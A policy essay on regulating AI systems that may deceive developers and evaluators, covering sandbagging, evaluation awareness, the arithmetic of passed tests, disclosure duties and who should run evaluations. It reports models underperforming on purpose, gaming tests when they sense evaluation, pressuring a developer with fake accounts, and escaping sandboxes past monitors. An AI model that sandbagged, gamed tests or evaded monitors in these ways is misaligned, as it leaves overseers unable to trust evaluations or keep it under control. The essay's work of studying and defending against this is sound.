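# Governing AI systems that may deceive: evaluation, disclosure and the responsibilities of developers and deployers

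## AI systems that mislead: definitions, parties and the problem for regulators

Developers train large AI models on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they find out what a model can do, and what it tends to do, mostly by testing it. Governments have built much of their AI regulation on those tests and on what companies publish about them. AI deception, the tendency of some models to behave in ways that create false beliefs in the people who use or test them, makes both less reliable. If a model hides a dangerous skill during a test, its developer can sincerely believe the skill is absent and pass that mistake on to officials, customers and the public. The worry is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them.

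### What counts as deception

Much of the literature works from a definition in a survey in the journal *Patterns*, *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024). *AI deception* defines deception as behaviour that systematically creates false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The outcome can be almost anything that training rewards, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. This functional definition depends on what the behaviour does and leaves open whether the system has beliefs or intentions.

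Deception in this sense requires little mental life. The paper's preprint, *AI Deception* (2023), describes a simulated robot that misled human reviewers without being aware of them. Researchers at OpenAI trained the robot to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever the reviewers approved. The reviewers watched through a single camera, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines deception by observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness or subjective experience.

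*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for deception. A sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and takes an action that is reasonable given that belief and that benefits, or could benefit, the sender. The belief must also differ from the sender's own. This last condition makes the definition partly psychological, because it presupposes that a model has something like a belief. In a test, though, the answers the same model gives when nothing is at stake can serve as a workable substitute for its beliefs.

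### One low score, four explanations

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 multiple-choice questions about making dangerous pathogens, with four answers to each, and the model gets 27 right. Guessing would get about 25 right. The developer concludes that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon and releases it without extra safeguards. Whether this is deception depends on why the model scored 27.

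A poor or erratic score doesn't by itself qualify as deception, because it may come from error. Perhaps the model doesn't know the material, and 27 is an accurate result. Or it does know the material, and the test failed to bring it out because the prompts were clumsy or the answer format was confusing. The developer then holds a false belief and the model goes on sale. One might call the sale a benefit, but it has no systematic connection to the false belief. Chen and colleagues give three signs that distinguish deception from a mistake that happens to be beneficial: the misleading output becomes more likely as its benefit rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.

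Training can also produce the low score with no plan behind it. Developers tune models on human ratings, and many models come out of this with a habit of sycophancy, or flattery: they tell users what the users seem to want to hear. If the testers' prompts make it plain that they hope to find a harmless model, a sycophantic one may oblige. That exact case is hypothetical, but the preprint by Park and colleagues reports a relative of it. Researchers gave a model profiles of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users, and its accuracy on a set of factual questions dropped for the uneducated ones. A tester who types carelessly could, on that evidence, meet a weaker model than a well-read criminal would. This is deception in the functional sense without being strategic. (A model that openly refuses the questions also scores badly, but it deceives nobody as long as the developer counts refusals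 separately.)

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a low score serves some goal of the system and the system adapts its behaviour to the chance of detection. On a test of skill, researchers call this sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than the model could. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and then that scoring above 50% would stop its deployment. The model did worse than it did without the second message, and it wrote that it needed to underperform in its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a similar chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 model, which was answering questions that tested dangerous skills under a warning that a high score might lead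 to the removal of the skill. In it, the model raises the possibility of self-sabotage and calls it a "devious alignment scenario". This shows that the model considered the idea but doesn't prove that it acted on it.

The remaining possibility is that a person rigged the result. A developer facing expensive safeguards could instruct or train its model to fail. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then told the models what accuracy to aim for. The models that reasoned well and followed instructions well were the most prone to sandbag on request. Volkswagen did something equivalent with its diesel cars, which ran clean during emissions tests and emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution on the road. Nobody needed to ask what the engines wanted. Human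 misuse differs from the other explanations in one way that matters a great deal for policy, which is that the developer knows the truth. (The exception is an outsider who plants a hidden trigger in the model, in which case the developer is in the dark again.)

Nobody can tell from the score alone which of these explanations is right. Testers have to measure sandbagging against the model's real ability, which they may not know, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out. The paper therefore takes harmless data-analysis questions that the model has already answered correctly and presents them again with a note calling them a test of the ability to falsify research. A large drop in correct answers suggests that the note caused it, though some drop would appear anyway because a model that got a question right by luck may miss it the second time. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding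 Loss of Control* (2026) also uses paired prompts. One pair presents hazardous questions under apparent monitoring and then as if nobody were watching. Another presents harmless questions with and without a warning that a score over a threshold will block deployment.

A score can also be low enough to suggest deliberate underperformance. On 100 four-way questions, pure guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A model that gets 12 is three standard deviations below that average, so it can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists have used this reasoning for decades to detect feigned impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models instructed to underperform. The models shifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the method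 did not detect their underperformance. It would not flag the 27 in the example either, because that score is above the chance average.

### Do present models have goals?

Strategic deception seems to require a goal, and researchers disagree about whether today's systems have any. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare the study of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend while appearing to comply) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unwittingly cued the animals. They criticise a widely cited study of sandbagging in which experimenters told or trained models to give wrong answers to hazardous questions. The models did so, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation that they were following instructions. In more elaborate scenarios,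 the model plays a company's assistant under heavy pressure to reach some objective, and when it misbehaves it may simply be playing the part. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the risk, but they want studies to use control conditions and rely less on anecdotes.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's errors into bias, which repeats when the model attempts the same task again, and variance, which varies between attempts. It calls a failure incoherent to the extent that variance accounts for it. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. A system with a stable hidden goal should fail in a consistent direction, so Hägele and colleagues expect AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal. This is less reassuring for the pathogen test, because incoherence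 builds up over long tasks and picking a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is a very short one.

Park and colleagues cautiously lean the other way. Their preprint draws on functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the function it serves, whatever the system is made of. On this view, if attributing a goal to a model best predicts its behavior, that is some evidence that the model has the goal. They concede that stricter theories also require the right kind of internal representations. But even if models only ever play roles, they argue, a model can still learn to adopt deceptive ones, sometimes when nobody expects it.

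In the most systematic review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies for the quality of their evidence and rated strategic deception "weakly plausible". This means that the evidence points towards it but has serious flaws. One flaw is that goal-directed deception is hard to tell from pattern matching under artificial prompts. The rating is not an estimate of probability, and it covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

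A regulator mostly doesn't need to settle whether a model schemed, flattered or played a role. If a misleading score of 27 leads a developer to release the pathogen model without safeguards, the public faces the same danger in each case. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the sceptics roughly this answer in *Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers*. The regulator does need to know whether the score changes when the prompt suggests a test, or when a high score would have consequences for the model, and experiments can establish that. The sceptics' demands still apply to these experiments, because without a control condition nobody can say whether the low scores would also appear in a real test without such a cue.

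The remedy also depends on why a system misleads. Better prompts may fix an error, but a system that adapts may get around each new check, which is why Duan and colleagues treat strategic deception as the most severe case. Because the evidence is weak, Uuk and colleagues conclude that governments should fund better evaluation, without dismissing the risk or taking resources away from risks with firmer evidence.

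### Who knows what

The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it (the EU AI Act calls this party the "provider"). A deployer uses someone else's model in its own product or work. In the running example, the deployer might be a software firm that builds a laboratory assistant on top of the pathogen model, and the user is the scientist who types questions into that assistant. An evaluator tests the model and may be part of the developer or a government. An evaluator that belongs to neither is called a third-party evaluator. The regulator enforces the rules.

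The developer sees the model's outputs and reasoning traces first and in the greatest quantity. It also knows what data went into training, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and it may have a stronger in-house model that outsiders have never seen. Other parties have less information. A third-party evaluator sees as much as its access allows, and the regulator gets the reports that the law requires. The deployer can read the transparency report, which developers publish with a new model to describe its uses, risks and tests. The user sees little more than the product. Duan and colleagues write that everyone downstream depends heavily on what the developer discloses.

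Deployers and users see the model at work in conditions that no tester thought of. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But the developer or the regulator learns of such problems only if somebody reports them. With internal deployment, where a company uses its own model before or without releasing it, there may be no outsider to report them. Duan and colleagues regard internal deployment as the most acute case, since companies use current models to design and evaluate the next ones, and a mistaken belief about one model can carry over into its successors.

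Policy therefore has to close a testing gap, because the model may mislead the developer, and a disclosure gap, because the developer may withhold what it knows from everyone else. Bengio and colleagues treat the underlying problems separately, as limits of scientific understanding and as "information asymmetries". They note that companies have legitimate reasons for withholding some information, such as protecting trade secrets and security. But withholding information can also hide bad practice. Competition makes both gaps worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

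The gaps call for different tools, and a tool that fully closes one can leave the other unchanged. If the pathogen model was sandbagging and its developer publishes the result of 27 in good faith, the developer has complied with any possible disclosure law, but the public is still misinformed about the model. Better science inside the company would not help if the developer rigged the test.

Better testing addresses the testing gap. Disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, inspections and penalties address the disclosure gap, but they cannot reveal what nobody at the company knows. Third-party evaluators help with both gaps because they can report what they find without relying on the company's account, though a model that deceives its developer may well deceive them too. Incident reporting can also help with both, since ordinary use may expose what testing missed and the law requires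 the company to report it. Uuk and colleagues caution that in the gravest cases there may be no incident that anyone can detect or undo.

Government approval does not close either gap on its own, because the official who makes the decision sees the same figure of 27. But it gives that official a reason, and perhaps the power, to demand better evidence. Rules that divide duties between developers and deployers determine who must inform whom. Liability gives developers that expect to pay for harm a financial reason to look harder for hidden skills, but it also gives them a reason not to look if the law punishes only what the company knew.

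### Where the policy debate began

In a survey circulated in 2023 and published in May 2024, Park and colleagues set out an early programme for regulating AI deception. Much of their evidence came from games. Meta had trained CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, and had tried to make it honest, but it made promises to other players while planning to break them. They also cited a simulation of evolution in which the experimenter used a test to eliminate digital organisms that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during the test and quickly otherwise.

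Park and colleagues' main proposal was to class any AI system capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable" by default under the EU AI Act, then still a draft, which sorted systems into four levels of risk. High-risk systems would be subject to duties such as risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight, and unacceptable ones would be banned. They included game-playing systems like CICERO, arguing that the underlying techniques spread. They also called for "bot-or-not" laws that would require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and AI-generated images to carry a visible mark, such as a thick red border. They asked governments to fund research on detection, including consistency checks on a model's answers and "lie detectors" that compare a model's outputs with its internal representations.

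Seen from late 2026, the programme addresses the two gaps unevenly. Bot-or-not laws protect users from the real harm of mistaking a machine for a person, but they do nothing about models that deliberately underperform on tests. Detection research addresses the testing gap directly. The risk class came with a demand that developers postpone deployment until reliable safety tests had proved a system trustworthy. That demand assumes the tests can be reliable, which a deceptive model puts in doubt.

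The EU's AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation and deception but does not put systems capable of deception in a separate class. The accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Attention has meanwhile moved from the deception of users towards the deception of developers and evaluators. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, proposed a red line against systems that can consistently cause their designers or regulators to misjudge the systems' danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception* (March 2026), a brief for the Secretary-General, distinguishes deception from ordinary mistakes and hallucinations. The Board warned that tools for detecting and controlling deception were not keeping pace, and called for shared evaluation standards.

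## What a passed safety test shows when the model may recognise the test

The shared evaluation standards that the UN board called for have to start from how much evidence a test result provides. A regulator can treat a pass as evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would be less likely to pass the test than a safe one.

### The arithmetic of a pass

In the pathogen example, a model "passes" when it scores close to chance. We assume a 10% chance before the test that the model is dangerous, meaning it could actually help someone make a pathogen. We also assume that safe models pass 95% of the time, because a few score above the threshold by luck, and that dangerous models pass 30% of the time, because clumsy prompts sometimes fail to bring out a skill. All these figures are illustrative.

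Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.034, or 3.4%

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 30 of those pass, while 855 of the 900 safe ones pass. So 30 of the 885 models that pass are dangerous. The test is useful because a model that passes is about two-thirds less likely to be dangerous than an untested one.

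Suppose the dangerous model recognises 80% of tests and passes those as often as a safe model would. Its overall pass rate rises to 82% (0.8 × 95% plus 0.2 × 30%), so a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.8%. If it recognises every test, a pass leaves that chance at 10%.

| Tests the dangerous model recognises | Its pass rate | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
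|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 80% | 82% | 8.8% | 29% |
| All | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Test recognition weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Even at an 80% recognition rate, a failure almost triples the estimated probability that the model is dangerous, so a regulator who discounts passes because models may recognise tests shouldn't discount failures as heavily.

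Running more tests may help less than one would expect. If a dangerous model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each test, ten straight passes would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 2.5%. But tests written by the same people may well share a style. If there is instead an 80% chance that a dangerous model recognises all ten tests and a 20% chance that it recognises none of them, ten passes lower the figure only to 8.2%.

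All of this assumes that a dangerous model which recognises a test also changes its behaviour in response. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and "evaluation gaming" for changing its behaviour in the test so that the result misleads. Gaming requires awareness but doesn't always follow from it, and many of the published figures cover only awareness.

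### Noticing a test and acting on it

Researchers had some evidence of both by 2025. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a study of training designed to reduce scheming. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, describes a case from the two organisations' research that resembles the mathematics experiment in Summerfield and colleagues' account, but with a chemistry test. Duan and colleagues cite the September study among the causal evidence that models behave better when they believe they are being evaluated. If they do, a model that takes fewer bad actions after anti-scheming training may have improved, or it may have become more likely to recognise a test.

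Models can develop this awareness without being deliberately trained for it. In March 2026 OpenAI and Apollo reported that, as training aimed at capabilities continued, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games. The finding does not show how often this reasoning changed what the models did.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' awareness of being tested. The researchers placed four models in simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. Another AI model simulated the users and the replies from the software tools. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the ones that humans reviewed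 were all false alarms.

Souly and colleagues then counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI had no access to GPT-5's reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test. A mention is also weak evidence that a model is gaming the test, because the models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

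The researchers also asked models to tell tests from real work. AISI staff had logs of their coding sessions with a Claude model, and the researchers recreated the same everyday tasks in the test environment. When shown one transcript of each kind, the best model identified the test 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. Better simulation can fix an unrealistic environment, but a test of rare, high-stakes behaviour still needs a rare, high-stakes task, which models may recognise as a test.

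A test result may still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. If the same tasks come up in real use, the model will suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test will be representative. A rate of evaluation awareness therefore means little without knowing how often the same model suspects a test during real work.

In some tests, newer models are far more likely to raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's testing of models before release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Chinese models recognise tests as well. Constantin's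 *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore safety lab, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness.

The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was, let alone how often it behaved differently as a result. In the illustrative example, if a dangerous model recognised 96% of tests but never acted on that recognition, a model that passed would have a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. If it acted on it every time, the chance would be 9.8%. The AISI figure is compatible with anything in between.

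Anthropic's own measurement for Mythos 5.2, published in November, comes closer to measuring behaviour. cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An investigator reviewed transcripts from automated audits using interpretability tools, which produce readouts of a model's internal computations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

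cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection seems fair. A judge who links awareness to a choice has not observed what the model would have chosen without it, and the choice could be a harmless one.

Finding that out requires paired prompts that differ only in the cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on another new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a honeypot, a staged task that tempts the model to misbehave, here by taking a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the share only from 57% to 53%.

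This does measure changed behaviour, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result covers one environment and one cue, which peralice picked because it had been the most telling in earlier trials. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with an exploitable flaw. If the effect is real, a developer who reported only the 7% would make the model look about five times more honest than it did on the same task without the cue.

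Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

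Hsu and Arnesen's null result is easier to reconcile with peralice's result than it looks, because peralice's extra line also disclosed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. If this explains the difference, regulators should worry more about whether a model knows what the testers want to see than about whether it knows it is being tested.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the government tester AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. The improvement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

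In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A questionnaire about its intentions would not have revealed this. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation, which fits the asymmetry between failures and passes in the arithmetic.

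In its documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. However, a failure in testing does not predict how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use. Anthropic cautions that its auditors deliberately search for failures and often tailor scenarios to particular models, so rates from such audits are rough and hard to compare.

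### What a rule could ask of the evidence

A law that only requires developers to test their models would accept a pass even if the model had recognised the test. Writing about third-party evaluations, OpenAI proposes that evaluators share the available evidence that a result is valid, such as how they checked whether the model earned credit through a shortcut or refused in ways that obscured what it could do. Legislators could require this of whoever runs the tests.

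The duty could cover the rate of evaluation awareness in the test and in comparable real use, along with a controlled comparison of behaviour with and without a cue. The controlled comparison is the most informative of these, and cheema found it missing for Mythos 5.2. Reporting the same measures for each new model would also help. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

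Testers can also try to make recognition less likely. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests looking at real conversations, since hand-written prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Duan and colleagues recommend activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal computations during a test to suppress its awareness of being tested. The steered model differs somewhat from the one customers will use, so testers need to validate its results separately.

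A legal limit on evaluation awareness would be a mistake, at least for now. Souly and colleagues call the methods for measuring it "nascent", and counting the times a model says it suspects a test misses the suspicions it doesn't state. A limit would also reward developers whose models merely stop mentioning tests. Letting evaluators return no verdict would be more useful, because a rule that recognises only passes and fails forces an inconclusive assessment to be recorded as one or the other. According to a LessWrong thread by Ivanov, Apollo did roughly this with Claude Opus 4.6, giving evaluation awareness as a reason why it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

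Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, is a separate requirement. A developer could report which tools, prompts and extra training the testers used, how long they tried, and whether results were still improving when they stopped. Better elicitation helps mainly when it also works on a model that is holding back. In the illustrative example, better elicitation that cuts the dangerous model's pass rate from 30% to 10% would lower the chance of danger after a pass from 3.4% to 1.2%. But if the model still recognises 80% of tests and passes those as often as a safe model would, the same improvement lowers that chance only from 8.8% to 8.4%.

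Evaluators could replace the assumed 30% with a measured rate by running their own test on a model that researchers have told or trained to underperform, as in the sandbagging experiments, and recording how often the test misses a skill the model is known to have. The rate would be approximate, because a model made to underperform may be easier or harder to catch than one that does so on its own. No amount of elicitation can prove that a skill is absent, only that a particular effort failed to find it.

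A pass is more informative when evaluators can examine the model's written reasoning and internal computations, as GPT-5's uninformative score of zero shows. A rule could require evaluators to state what access they had, so that readers can tell whether a report of no sign of test recognition came from a proper check. Companies worry about trade secrets and security, so a regulator would need to restrict who gets such access.

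Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the AISI tests could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that they were being monitored. Training can also make the reasoning less trustworthy, so Duan and colleagues want developers to check their training methods for that effect. Readings of a model's internal computations don't depend on what it writes, but an investigator still has to interpret them, and AISI cautions that future models' internals may be harder for humans to understand.

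The remaining requirement is monitoring after release, and during internal use before it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes the case from one example. Anthropic had put an early Mythos model through a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use it widely as an agent, and the most concerning behaviours emerged only in the monitored use that followed. Long runs on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. (Some experts go further and argue that certain agents cannot be tested safely at all.)

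Developers can also use monitoring to check whether their tests predict how a model behaves in use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. Better results on those tests went along with safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Regulators should ask for this kind of evidence, though it covers only failures that someone had already noticed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists monitoring of training and of internal deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

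Monitors can also miss misbehaviour. AISI put models in a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, with a monitor that checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so undetected escapes made up roughly one run in six. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But in the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that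 many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A regulator that relies on monitoring to make up for a doubtful test result should therefore also ask for the monitor's measured miss rate.

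## Who should evaluate the models

A regulator that asks for a monitor's miss rate, or for a comparison of behaviour with and without a cue, must also decide whose figures to trust. An independent evaluator is less likely to play down a problem to keep a client, but the model can fool it just as easily.

The evaluator's independence matters much more when the tests themselves work, as the pathogen example shows. A pass from an honest evaluator lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 10% to 3.4%. If the evaluator instead reports half of all failures as passes, dangerous models get a passing report 65% of the time and safe ones 97.5%, so the chance of danger after a pass is 6.9%, about double. But if the dangerous model recognises 80% of tests, the same dishonesty raises the chance only from 8.8% to 9.4%.

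### Five possible evaluators

The main candidates differ in who pays them and in what happens when they find an unwelcome result. The table gives a typical design for licensed organisations and officials stationed inside a company, because much depends on the law that sets them up.

| Evaluator | Who chooses and pays | What it may see | What it may publish | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
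| Developer's own team | The developer | Potentially everything | What management approves | Management decides |
| Auditor the developer hires | The developer | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | Management or the board decides |
| Licensed independent verification organisation | The developer, from a list the government approves | What the licensing rules guarantee | A summary, with the full report going to the regulator | The developer loses or fails to get certification |
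| Government institute | The government | What the developer agrees to share, unless a law compels more | Its findings, apart from secrets it has agreed to protect | A warning to the developer, ministers or the public |
| Government evaluators inside the company | The government | Potentially what staff see, as they see it | Little, since reports go to the regulator | The regulator acts, if the law gives it the power |

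The developer's own team has the best access to the model and can evaluate it fastest. It can test the model during training without sharing secrets outside the company. Commenters cited in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, said that in-house assessments also build a company's capacity to make its AI trustworthy and give independent evaluators something to verify. But the team works for the people who want to release the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

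A hired auditor is a little less exposed to that pressure and can compare practices across companies, but it may have so little to work with that even an honest audit misses a great deal. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants more access, it normally does so under a one-off contract, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

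Licensing gives the government power over auditors because it can revoke their licences. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up in 2002 to oversee the accountants of listed companies. That board decides who may perform audits, and it can investigate and fine auditors. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The advantage is speed and skill, since private firms can hire and adapt faster than most ministries, but licensing doesn't change who pays the auditor.

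A government institute can publish unfavourable results without losing a client. The UK's AISI has reported, for example, how often Mythos 5.2 escaped a sandbox unnoticed. But its access is weaker, and it could not see GPT-5's reasoning. It cannot block a release, and it relies largely on developers' cooperation, so it has some reason to avoid offending them. Security is also a concern, since Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI evaluation.

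The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, with a 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. Government evaluators can also be independent of companies but still subject to politics. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out that on his first day in office President Trump revoked the Biden order that imposed duties on developers, 17 months before he signed the voluntary version.

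Governments buy AI, so they can set evaluation requirements through their contracts without passing new laws. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo to US defence, intelligence and standards bodies, recommends that agencies write acceptable failure rates for scheming tests into their contracts for prototypes. It also recommends that agencies record the results they expect before running the tests and compare them with the actual results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. The memo adds tests of whether the agency could contain a model that schemed undetected.

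Evaluators placed inside the company would solve a timing problem that outside testers can't. The worst behaviour of Anthropic's early Mythos model appeared only in internal use, after its 24-hour review, and no outside team could have finished its work in a day. A resident official could read the monitoring logs as they came in, without sensitive files leaving the company's machines. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would provide for such evaluators.

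Government evaluators can become too close to the company they evaluate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A government salary may not prevent this, particularly if the official hopes for a job at the company. Rotating officials and requiring a waiting period before they can take such a job would help, as would a way to report problems without going through the company. But officials would still need enough skill to recognise a problem, and the government would be competing with the company to hire people with that skill.

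### The White House accord

The largest current experiment uses hired auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. (The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX.)

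The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. It set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. The White House published the deadlines that evening, and Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

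| Commitment in the accord | Step agreed on 3 December | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment | Announce a roadmap and timeline for the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
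| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

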